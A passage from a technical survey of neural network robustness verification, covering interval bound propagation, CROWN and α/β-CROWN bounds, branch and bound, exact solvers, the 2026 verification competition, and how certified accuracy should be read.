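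Wang and colleagues state the general version for a fixed radius. Suppose a continuous classifier is robust at radius ε on a finite set of inputs, and its output never equals the decision threshold anywhere in their perturbation boxes. Then some network gives the same labels and has an interval certificate at radius ε for each of those inputs. To prove this, they choose δ smaller than the minimum distance between the classifier's output and the threshold over those boxes.

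The impossibility also depends on real-number arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, of which there are finitely many, so a network's output can jump from 1 to −1 between neighbouring inputs without passing through zero. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that floating-point networks can have exact intervals. For any target function, some network computes the function's floating-point rounding, and IBP on that network returns the exact minimum and maximum over every box of inputs between −1 and 1. This holds even for networks without a nonlinear activation function, because rounding errors supply the nonlinearity. This proof, too, shows only that such a network exists, not that training could find it.

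### Networks with one hidden layer

Mirman and colleagues prove a limit for networks with a single hidden layer at one fixed radius, α. They place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and require the output to be exactly −1 or 1 at each point. No such network can have interval certificates at radius α for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Certification is therefore impossible for nine or more points at α = 0.5, and for 25 or more at α = 0.1.

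The output has to turn round at every point, and each turn needs ReLUs that change the slope. A ReLU that switches on as x increases stays on for all larger x. Far along the line, many ReLUs are therefore active with slopes that cancel in the true output and add up in the IBP radius. A simple zigzag network,

−1 + ReLU(x − 2) − 2 ReLU(x − 4) + 2 ReLU(x − 6) − …,

has eight active ReLUs at the ninth point. Within 0.5 of that point, the output lies between −1.5 and −0.5, but the IBP interval is [−8.5, 6.5]. Some ReLUs could face the other way, which would share the excess between the two ends of the line, but the theorem shows that this only delays the failure.

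The zigzag is robust at every radius below 1. For any finite set of labelled points on a line, some network with one hidden layer is robust at every radius below half the smallest distance between points. The theorem therefore limits what IBP can certify about such networks, rather than what they can compute.

However, it depends heavily on the requirement that all outputs have the same size. Without it, the network

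−1 + 6 ReLU(x − 2.5) − 36 ReLU(x − 4.5) + 216 ReLU(x − 6.5) − …

has interval certificates at radius 0.5 for any number of alternating points. Its intervals around the first four are [−1, −1], [5, 11], [−55, −13] and [101, 359]. Each new ReLU is strong enough to outweigh the accumulated excess of all the earlier ones. The price is an output that reaches about −1.7 million at the ninth point, so the result is better read as a limit on one-layer networks with outputs of moderate size than on all of them.

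### Exact bounds with tighter methods

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) later studied which piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute, have a network with exact bounds on every box. They also studied whether methods tighter than IBP give exact bounds for more of these functions. One such method, the triangle relaxation, encloses the bent line of an unstable ReLU in the smallest possible triangle. No convex method that treats each ReLU separately is tighter. Multi-neuron relaxations also use relations between several neurons in a layer.

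| Bounding method | Monotone functions of one input | Convex functions of one input | All functions of one input | max(x, y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | unknown in 2023 | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | unknown in 2023 | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"Yes" means every function of that kind has some network with exact bounds. IBP fails on convex functions such as |x| because of their non-invertible points.

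The failure on max(x, y) is surprising because the function's exact range on a box is easy to compute. The natural network for it is y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation bounds ReLU(x − y) above by (x − y + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1 this is 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network avoids the problem. Close enough to a suitable point on the line x = y, they can replace any network for max(x, y) with one that has a single ReLU, without loosening the triangle bounds, and the single-ReLU network has the same problem.

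A multi-neuron relaxation can add the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which lowers the bound to exactly 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that every continuous piecewise linear function on a given input region can be expressed by a network for which the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation of this kind gives exact bounds. Their construction needs the exact bounds in advance, so it isn't a practical way to obtain them.

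The same paper shows that even this relaxation can be arbitrarily loose on other networks. In one example, two hidden neurons can take values such as (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never (1, 1), and the remaining layers compute the sum of their distances from 1. The true minimum of this sum is 1. But a convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the sum is 0, so the relaxation can't return a lower bound above 0.

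These results concern exact bounds. If a small error is acceptable, the approximation theorem already gives networks for max(x, y) and every other continuous function that IBP can bound closely. A tighter method may still allow a smaller network, or more networks to choose from. For a convex function of one input with n bends, Baader, Müller and colleagues show that each ReLU can face left or right, and that the triangle bounds are exact for all 2ⁿ resulting networks. With a simple form of DeepPoly, only one network of a comparable form has exact bounds. They suggest that tighter methods could therefore produce better networks if researchers can overcome the optimisation problems that favour IBP in training.

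### Whether the theorem explains the accuracy gap

Mirman and colleagues present their impossibility theorem as an explanation for the low accuracy of certified networks. When they wrote, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%, while ordinary networks exceeded 95% on unaltered images. But the theorem rules out certificates at every radius up to the midpoint between classes, whereas a benchmark requires certificates at only one radius, such as 2/255.

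That radius is usually far from the midpoint. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets. In all four, the classes were at least 2r apart, with r much larger than the usual ε. The paper proves that for data separated in this way, some classifier labels every image correctly and is robust at radius r. The classifier is based on a slowly changing function, so at a smaller radius the function stays some distance from the decision threshold. The fixed-radius theorem of Wang and colleagues then implies that some network labels all of these images correctly and has an interval certificate for each. The three-point theorem does not rule out 100% certified accuracy on such a dataset.

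One of Mirman and colleagues' own observations also counts against their explanation. The theorem doesn't hold for activation functions that both fall and rise, such as the absolute value. With |x| as the activation, IBP computes the range of 1 − |x| exactly and certifies all three points at every radius below 1. If the theorem were the main obstacle in practice, such activations should help, but in preliminary experiments they made neither training nor certification easier. Mirman and colleagues take this as a hint that a more general limit exists, but it could equally mean that the obstacle lies elsewhere.

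Although a perfect network exists, it may be astronomically large, gradient descent may not find it, and it may do badly on new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the main difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data. It mostly uses classifiers whose outputs can't change faster than their inputs, which gives robustness guarantees without interval bounds. Loose intervals therefore can't be the only reason certified accuracy is low.

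## Deciding the inputs that intervals leave unproven

When IBP leaves an input unproven, more computation can often settle whether the network is robust there. A search may find an attack, a tighter bound may prove robustness, and an exact solver does one or the other if it has enough time. These methods differ so much in the computation they need that the order matters. When Kaulen and colleagues tune a network, they try IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, then CROWN, and run each method only on inputs that the less demanding ones left undecided. They reserve complete verification for the networks that perform best.

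### Searching for an attack

An attack search can prove that a network isn't robust by finding an input in the perturbation box that the network mislabels. You can check the result by confirming that the input lies in the box and running the network on it once, regardless of how the search worked. The counterexamples that tools report sometimes fail this check. Ladner and colleagues report that a last-minute bug in Agate, an entrant in the 2026 verification competition, made its counterexamples invalid. Agate came last of 13 tools, and its developer gives the bug as one reason.

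Failing to find an attack doesn't prove that an input is robust. In the example from Gowal and colleagues described earlier, PGD from 10 starting points missed an attack that an exhaustive search then found. More starting points don't necessarily help. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, picked two MNIST images on which PGD found no attack even from 100,000 random starting points. A different search found attacks from more than 50,000 of the same points.

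PGD follows the gradient at a single input, so it can get stuck at a local peak of the loss. Wang and colleagues propose a search that takes its direction from a small box instead. It encloses the network's output on that box between two parallel linear functions of the input and moves along their common slope. If the bounds prove the small box safe, the search enlarges it, up to about half of ε, until the bounds no longer rule out an attack. PGD then continues from there, so the failed proof helps guide the search.

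On three adversarially trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, this raised the attack's success rate from 39.2% to 56.2%, from 34.4% to 44.4% and from 7.2% to 11.6%. On the first network, it succeeded on more than a quarter of the images where PGD had failed.

An exact solver can measure how many vulnerable images PGD misses. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues ran both on four small MNIST networks for which the solver reached a definite answer on every image. Their error rates imply that PGD missed between 9% and 12% of the correctly labelled images that were vulnerable to attack.

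Some software treats a failed search for violations as a proof. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, estimates the output range by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as proved if the estimate contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". SoundnessBench, one of the competition's benchmarks, includes counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD in order to catch false proofs, whatever their cause.

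### Keeping track of shared terms

Zonotopes use affine arithmetic, which gives each neuron a formula instead of an interval. The formula's unknowns lie between −1 and 1 and represent the changes to the inputs. An earlier section used zonotopes to prove network A robust, which worked because the network's hidden neurons share a term. Affine layers only scale and add these formulas, so they lose no precision.

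Network A is an easy case because none of its ReLUs is unstable. Consider another network, C, with one input x in [−1, 1] and 0 as the clean input:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.2), margin = h₂ − h₁ + 1.5.

If x is above 0.2, both ReLUs are on, x cancels and the margin is 0.3. Otherwise the margin is 0.5 − x, which is at least 0.3. Network C is therefore robust. IBP allows h₂ = 0 together with h₁ = 2, so its lower bound on the margin is −0.5.

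The second ReLU is unstable, since its input ranges from −1.2 to 0.8. Affine arithmetic replaces it with a straight line and adds a new unknown, e′, to cover the error. With x = e, the usual choice of line has slope 0.8/2 = 0.4 and gives

h₂ = 0.16 + 0.4e + 0.24e′.

The margin becomes 0.66 − 0.6e + 0.24e′, which is at least −0.18. This bound is tighter than IBP's, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove robustness. The formula also lets h₂ fall to −0.48, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. Krukowski and colleagues use a flatter line, which keeps h₂ at or above −0.19 but loosens the bound on this margin to −0.37.

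Every unstable ReLU adds an unknown that the verifier must track through later layers, so the amount of computation depends on the input as well as the network.

Krukowski and colleagues compared the widths of affine and IBP output ranges on several image classifiers, using points close to the decision boundary. They also ran each network on 1,000 random points from each box. The true output range contains the range of these samples and lies inside the affine range, so its width is between the two. On medium and large convolutional networks for MNIST, the affine widths were close to the sampled ones, so they were nearly optimal. IBP's widths were far larger, and even at moderate perturbations they were often 1 for an output probability, which provides no information. The gap was smaller for networks trained with IBP, and it shrank further as the training ε grew.

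They also tested doubleton arithmetic, which stores accumulated errors in a separate, often rotated, coordinate system. It gave nearly the same interval widths, but its running time grows with the cube of the widest layer's size, and it took unacceptably long on even a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

### Straight lines around a ReLU

CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines that need not be parallel. Le and colleagues give the formulas. If the ReLU's input z ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, then

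αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope is a free choice.

To bound a margin from below, CROWN works backwards from the output, layer by layer. It replaces each neuron with its linear lower bound if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its linear upper bound if the coefficient is negative, then collects terms. The result is a linear function of the network's input, whose minimum over the perturbation box is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of its absolute coefficients. CROWN takes absolute values only at this last step, so contributions of opposite sign from different paths can cancel first.

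In network C, h₂ has a positive coefficient, so the margin is at least

α(x − 0.2) − (x + 1) + 1.5.

The minimum is at x = 1, where this equals 0.8α − 0.5. CROWN sets α in advance to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. Here the interval extends further below zero than above it, so CROWN sets α to 0 and does no better than IBP. α-CROWN instead adjusts α by gradient ascent on the bound. The bound becomes positive once α passes 0.625, and it is exact at α = 1.

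| Method | Lower bound on network C's margin |
| --- | --- |
| IBP | −0.5 |
| Affine arithmetic, usual line | −0.18 |
| CROWN | −0.5 |
| α-CROWN | 0.3 |
| True minimum | 0.3 |

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so α-CROWN remains sound even if you stop the optimisation early.

These bounds take longer to compute than IBP's. Lyu, Guo and colleagues timed several methods on an ordinarily trained MNIST classifier in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. IBP took 0.006 seconds per image and CROWN took 0.25 seconds, about 40 times as long. CROWN needs the input interval of every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines, and it gets each interval by working back to the input. Its computation therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, while IBP's grows linearly. CROWN-IBP works backwards only once, from the output, and took 0.011 seconds.

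Memory was a bigger obstacle. On a small four-layer convolutional network, CROWN needed more than 12 GB for a single CIFAR-10 image. A larger network didn't fit on the graphics card, and one image took about half an hour on an ordinary processor. α-CROWN repeats the backward calculation at every step of its optimisation.

### Why CROWN can be looser than IBP

CROWN is usually much tighter than IBP, but on networks trained with IBP it often gives far looser bounds. Lyu and colleagues traced this to the line CROWN uses as a lower bound on each ReLU. Suppose a ReLU's input ranges from −0.9 to 1. CROWN sets the line's slope α to 1, so the line drops to −0.9 at the left end, while IBP's lower bound is 0. IBP training also tunes the weights for constant bounds, so it has no mechanism for keeping sloping bounds tight.

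IBP is provably the special case of CROWN in which all the lines are horizontal. If CROWN keeps its sloping upper line but always uses α = 0 for unstable ReLUs, its bounds are never looser than IBP's. On an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, IBP gave a verified error of 70.10%. CROWN-IBP gave 85.66% with its usual lines and 70.01% with α = 0. Setting α = 0 also reduced the verified error from 100% to 70.05% for a relative of CROWN that requires less computation and carries linear bounds forward through the network.

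With α = 0, the gain over IBP is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Most neurons in an IBP-trained network are off throughout the box, and both methods bound those exactly. In an ordinarily trained network, more than 95% of the neurons were unstable, and the usual lines mostly gave tighter bounds than α = 0. No fixed rule suits both kinds of network, but all of these bounds are sound, so you can compute several and keep the highest lower bound.

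### A barrier for one neuron at a time

The triangle relaxation from the previous section is the tightest convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. The upper line and the lower lines with α = 0 and α = 1 bound the triangle. CROWN and zonotopes both use regions that contain it. Salman and colleagues tested how much a verifier could prove with the triangles themselves and the tightest hidden intervals that the triangles allow. They had to solve linear programs for every hidden neuron, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

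The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. "Error" is the share of test images that the network mislabels or that are open to attack. The exact solver had a one-hour time limit, so two rows give only a range for the error.

| Training and ε | Error according to the exact solver | Upper bound from triangles | Upper bound from a cheaper linear method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
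| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| Certified, 0.2 | 36.3% | 37.5% | 41.7% |

For the adversarially trained network, the solver proved robustness for at least 27% of the test images that the triangles could not certify. Faster or cleverer ways of computing the same kind of relaxation won't certify those images. Salman and colleagues also proved that methods based on the dual of the verification problem face the same limit for ReLU and other common activation functions.

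The barrier hardly matters for the networks with certified training, where the triangle relaxation gives an error bound within three percentage points of the exact error. Those networks were trained with the linear bounds, which take less compute, so one would expect the same pattern with IBP training.

A second experiment compared distances on ten images per dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest ε at which PGD found an attack was 1.5 to 5 times the largest ε that the relaxations could certify. Either PGD missed closer attacks or the relaxations were too loose, and this experiment doesn't show which. The solver's results suggest that looseness accounts for much of the gap.

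### Splitting the box

Even IBP can get past this barrier if you divide the problem into smaller ones. Take network A again, on a piece of the box that starts at a and has width w. Then h₁ lies in [a + 1, a + w + 1] and h₂ lies in [1 − a − w, 1 − a]. Their sum is at least 2 − w, and the rival's logit is 1, so the margin is at least

1 − w.

The whole box has width w = 2, which gives a bound of −1. Splitting it into two halves gives a bound of exactly 0, which isn't enough to prove robustness. With three equal pieces, w is 2/3 and the bound is 1/3 on each piece, so IBP proves network A robust.

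Branch and bound automates this. It computes a lower bound on the margin over a region and, if the bound is positive, marks the region as proved. Otherwise it looks for an attack there. If it finds one, the input is not robust and the procedure stops. If not, it splits the region and repeats these steps on each part. The input is proved robust when no unproved regions are left.

How long this takes depends on how close the network comes to a wrong answer. If the true margin in network A were 0.01 instead of 1, the bound would be 0.01 − w, and proving robustness would take 201 equal pieces. If the correct class and its rival tied at some point, no number of pieces would make every bound positive.

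The number of inputs matters even more. Cutting every coordinate into three produces 243 pieces for five inputs, but more than 10^1465 for a CIFAR-10 image. A good procedure splits only where it has to, but that is rarely enough for a problem with thousands of inputs. Splitting the input box therefore suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which uses five numbers about nearby aircraft to recommend turns that avoid collisions.

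### Splitting the ReLUs

For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split on the state of an unstable ReLU. They constrain its input to be at least zero in one branch and at most zero in the other, so the ReLU is linear in both.

In network C, the branch with x ≥ 0.2 has h₂ = x − 0.2, and the margin is exactly 0.3. The branch with x ≤ 0.2 has h₂ = 0, and the margin is 0.5 − x. That expression can be as low as −0.5 on the whole box, so the proof has to use the condition x ≤ 0.2. With one input you could shorten the box, but in a real network the condition involves many inputs and cuts the box at an angle.

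A method called β-CROWN builds such conditions into the linear bounds. In the second branch, β(x − 0.2) is never positive for any β ≥ 0, so

0.5 − x + β(x − 0.2)

is still a lower bound on the margin. At β = 1 it equals 0.3 for every x, which completes the proof. The verifier finds a good β by gradient ascent, as it does for α.

Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact minimum of each margin, so branch and bound is complete. But n unstable ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, about a billion for 30 neurons. Branch and bound avoids most of them when its bounds are tight enough to close branches early. With loose bounds, it has to split more ReLUs before it can close a branch.

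### Why no method is fast on every network

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but an algorithm that always decided quickly whether one exists could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

It is easy to see how a network can encode a puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and take the condition "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The neuron

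ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

returns 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Add up one such neuron per condition and subtract the total from 1, and the result is 1 only if all the conditions hold. Two more ReLUs per variable can detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Finding an input with the right outputs then means solving the puzzle. The competition includes 100 networks based on this idea, with up to 100 variables each. Their designer, Edoardo Manino, knows the correct answers in advance and uses the networks to test verifiers for bugs.

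NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the difficulty of a particular network also depends on how it computes its function. A stable neuron that passes on z can be written as

ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t

without changing any output. If t lies inside the range of z, both new ReLUs are unstable. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, generates harder test cases by destabilising neurons in networks while preserving what they compute.

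### Exact solvers

Mixed-integer programming handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. To describe an unstable ReLU with input z and output h, it needs one extra variable, a, which is 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. If you let a take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle from the barrier experiments. Solvers start from this relaxation and branch on a where necessary.

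IBP or a tighter method must still compute the bounds l and u. Tighter intervals shrink the triangles, and a neuron that they prove stable needs no extra variable.

Running times depend heavily on how the network was trained. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, the solver finished within the hour on every image for the networks with certified training. For an ordinarily trained network with only 200 hidden neurons, at ε = 0.05, it left about 41% of the images undecided, so the error could be anywhere from 53.4% to 94.0%. Reluplex, an earlier exact solver, could take several hours to find the smallest attack on one input to a network with 300 neurons.

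αβ-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, runs branch and bound on graphics cards. It combines the α and β optimisations with cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values, and it uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

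The methods that need little compute also do reasonably well by themselves. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if all three are inconclusive. It came ninth of 13, although the four tools ranked below it were all run on fewer benchmarks.

The competition report by Ladner and colleagues also includes a larger test of αβ-CROWN on six networks trained with recent certified training methods. For each network, the solver had up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. In the table, the share of images with an attack is the share correctly labelled minus the shares proved and undecided.

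| Network and ε | Correctly labelled | Proved robust | Attack found | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 20.4% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 21.8% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
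| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 9.5% | 4.0% |

The solver decided about 95% of the 60,000 cases. Undecided cases are most common at 2/255, where training leaves the intervals wider. A wider network raised their number there from 658 to 1,433.

Undecided cases also take up a lot of the computing time. At 1,000 seconds each, the 2,994 timeouts in this test add up to more than 830 hours. Kaulen and colleagues measured how much time a shorter limit would save on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Verifying their MTL-IBP networks took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. For SABR, the total fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. The same networks ranked best under both limits. On TinyImageNet, the limit had to be 250 seconds to leave the ranking unchanged. They conclude that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of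 spending ever more time on each image to prove robustness for a few more images.

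## What certified accuracy tells a user when the bounds are loose

Someone choosing a network usually sees percentages for a whole test set, two of which describe robustness. The error under attack is the share of images that the network mislabels, either unaltered or after an attack. The verified error, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy, also includes images whose robustness is unproven. The user wants to know the true error under perturbation, which is the share of test images that the network mislabels somewhere in the perturbation box. This lies between the error under attack and the verified error.

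### Two limits on the true error

For any network, any attack and any sound verifier,

error under attack ≤ true error ≤ verified error.

The true error is the share of images for which the network gets some point in the box wrong. It is at least the share of images on which an attack succeeds and at most the share without a proof, since a proof shows that the network gets every point in the box right. The difference between these two limits is the share of images with neither a successful attack nor a proof. A stronger attack can raise the lower limit, and a tighter verifier can reduce the upper one. Loose bounds can therefore make a network look less robust than it is, but they can't make it look more robust.

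Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are lower and upper limits on a network's robust accuracy only if both are measured on the same images. De Palma reports a TinyImageNet network that withstood AutoAttack on 32.30% of the test images and had a certified accuracy of 32.6%, which would be impossible on a single set of images. The certified accuracy covers only the first 500 images, and on the full test set it was 27.88%. For a network trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, certified accuracy was 5.6% on the first 500 images and 13.96% on the full set, so the first 500 are not a representative sample.

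### An example from ImageNet

In their 2018 ImageNet experiment, Gowal and colleagues also attacked normally trained and adversarially trained networks, using 10,000 validation images and ε = 1/255. The table divides those images into four groups.

| Training | Mislabelled unaltered | Attack found | Unproven | Proved robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 51.16% | 0% | 0% |
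| Adversarial | 51.52% | 18.51% | 29.97% | no useful certificate |
| IBP | 84.04% | 6.84% | 2.99% | 6.13% |

With IBP training, the error is 90.88% under PGD and the verified error is 93.87%, so the true error is uncertain by at most 2.99 percentage points. Gowal and colleagues computed the verified error with IBP alone because a complete solver was too slow for this network. With ordinary training, PGD succeeded on every image that the network had labelled correctly, which shows without a verifier that the true error is 100%.

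The adversarially trained network has an error of 70.03% under PGD and no useful certificate, so its true error could be anything from 70.03% to 100%. Its PGD error is more than 20 points lower than that of the network with certificates, but this doesn't prove it is more robust, because its range of possible true errors contains the other network's whole range.

The adversarially trained network would be no better than the other only if its true error were at least 90.88%. PGD would then have missed attacks on at least 20.85% of all images, which is more than half of the correctly labelled images open to attack. On the small MNIST networks that Salman and colleagues checked with an exact solver, PGD missed 9% to 12% of such images. Those networks are very different from this one, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* warns that adversarially trained networks often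 do worse against stronger attacks. Still, the adversarially trained network is probably the more robust of the two. It also labels 48% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 16% for the other network.

IBP training provides robustness proofs for 613 of the 10,000 images, and each proof holds against every possible attack within the box. A user who needs such proofs gets none from the other network. For most other purposes, 613 proofs don't justify losing 32 points of accuracy.

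In 2026, users still face a choice between a network with higher certified accuracy and one that withstands attacks on more images. De Palma's best network for this benchmark withstands AutoAttack on about 18% of the images and has a certified accuracy of about 14%. Its adversarially trained teacher withstands AutoAttack on 25%, but a complete verifier proved the teacher robust on none of the first 500 images.

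### Ranking two networks

If the ranges for two networks don't overlap, we know which has the lower true error on the test set. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the IBP-trained network of Gowal and colleagues has a true error between 2.11% and 2.23%. The true error of a network they trained with an earlier certified method is between 2.89% and 3.01%, so the IBP-trained network is more robust on these images. An adversarially trained network had an error of 1.34% under PGD, but we can't rank it against either network without a useful upper limit on its true error.

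Improvements in certified accuracy are often smaller than the range between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. De Palma compared CC-DIST with CC-IBP, the method it builds on, averaging six training runs for each. Each range in the table runs from the certified accuracy up to the accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Test images and ε | Robust accuracy of CC-DIST | Robust accuracy of CC-IBP |
| --- | --- | --- |
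| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.43% to 70.62% | 63.51% to 69.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.05% to 36.40% | 34.89% to 36.06% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.61% to 32.30% | 26.45% to 30.00% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 14.12% to 18.35% | 13.56% to 16.75% |

Every pair of ranges overlaps. The higher accuracy under attack suggests that CC-DIST produces more robust networks. But the gain in certified accuracy, taken alone, could also mean that the networks are equally robust and easier to verify, which would still benefit a user who needs proofs.

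Comparisons are even less reliable when the certificates come from different verifiers. De Palma lists a certified accuracy of 13.96% on ImageNet for one CC-DIST network, next to 6.13% for the network of Gowal and colleagues. The older figure comes from IBP alone and the newer one from branch and bound, so the verifier may account for part of the gain. But PGD failed on only 9.12% of the images for the older network, so even a perfect verifier could not have certified more than that. At least 4.8 of the 7.8 percentage points must therefore come from the network, with a small uncertainty because the older test used fewer validation images.

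Time limits also differ. De Palma allowed 600 seconds per image, while the earlier work whose setup he followed allowed 1,800 and Kaulen and colleagues allowed 1,000.

Two networks with nearly the same certified accuracy can differ greatly in their accuracy on unaltered images. In De Palma's comparison on TinyImageNet, an MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 27.73% and a CC-DIST network has 27.88%, but the MTL-IBP network labels 35.97% of the unaltered images correctly and the CC-DIST network labels 43.78% correctly.

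### Timeouts counted as errors

Gowal and colleagues count an image as an error if the solver can't settle it in time. For a small MNIST network trained with the earlier certified method, this happened for 3 of the 10,000 images at ε = 0.1, 18 at ε = 0.2 and 58 at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.3, the verified error is therefore at most 0.58 percentage points too high.

The convention is cautious, which suits a safety claim, because the reported certified accuracy includes only images with a proof. It also makes little difference to the result, since there are so few timeouts.

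A certified accuracy of 0% doesn't mean that every image can be attacked, because timeouts can make up most of the verified error when a network is hard to verify. One of De Palma's adversarially trained teachers labels 78.16% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and withstands AutoAttack at 8/255 on 41.62%, yet the verifier proved none of the first 500 images robust. For every image to be attackable, AutoAttack would have to have missed an attack on all of that 41.62%. This is possible, but the lack of proofs is hardly evidence for it, since verifiers usually fail on networks trained this way.

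Gowal and colleagues avoid this misreading by printing a dash instead of 100% when they have no useful certificate. The competition run by Ladner and colleagues also separates timeouts from violations. The clearest reports give the shares of images proved robust, successfully attacked and left undecided, as in the large test of αβ-CROWN in the previous section.

### What a certificate does not cover

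*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that users can easily overestimate the protection that certificates provide. A certificate shows that the label stays the same throughout a box, not that the label is right. A classifier that gives every image the same label would get a certificate for every input. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correctly labelled images, but users generally don't have the correct labels for new inputs.

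Suppose a deployed network receives an image that someone may have altered, and IBP certifies the box of radius ε around the received image. If the attacker changed each pixel by at most ε, the original image lies in that box, so the attack did not change the predicted label. If the attacker made larger changes, the received image could lie well inside the region of a wrong class, and the certificate would then be for the wrong label. As Cullen and colleagues stress, a certificate therefore doesn't show whether an input has been attacked.

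A certificate also doesn't cover changes outside the box. Rotating an image slightly, for example, can change many pixels by far more than 8/255. De Palma adds that high certified accuracy at one radius doesn't generally carry over to other kinds of change, or to images very different from the training data. *No Soundness in the Real World* emphasises that even within the box, a proof about a network in real-number arithmetic doesn't necessarily cover the floating-point network the user runs.

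On an ordinary network, IBP fails on nearly every input, so a missing certificate gives almost no information about the input. A certificate that does exist still rules out every attack within ε. Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable and actionable information a certification method may currently provide. Their argument doesn't fit loose interval bounds, but it makes more sense for methods whose failures correlate with real weaknesses.

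They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where no adversarial examples exist. This is a reason to keep certificates for individual inputs private, but the proofs are still valid.

### Where interval certificates are useful

Interval certificates are most useful for networks trained to have narrow intervals. For these networks, IBP proves nearly as many images robust as an exact solver does, with about as much computation as running the network twice, so a user can check each new input as it arrives. De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow for real-time use. Verifying his ImageNet networks took about 12 days.

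For other networks, IBP can still serve as a first filter before slower methods. Partial results also help, because IBP may rule out many of the 999 rival classes for an ImageNet image even if it can't rule out all of them. Before starting branch and bound, De Palma removes the classes that IBP or CROWN has already excluded, which leaves a smaller problem to solve.

Loose bounds also do less harm in a procedure that can refine them, such as certified training or an exact solver. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses bound propagation to calculate how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. The standard measure, the Shapley value, averages the effect of adding a feature over all subsets of the other features, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. The algorithm bounds the effect for a whole group of subsets at once and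 splits the group if the bounds are too wide. The bounds become exact once a group contains a single subset, so loose bounds slow the algorithm down but don't make its results incorrect.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses intervals to bound the weights a network could have after training, for example if someone had tampered with part of the data. Each interval operation takes at most four times the computation of the ordinary one. The paper recommends intervals as a baseline for large models, where more precise methods may be intractable.

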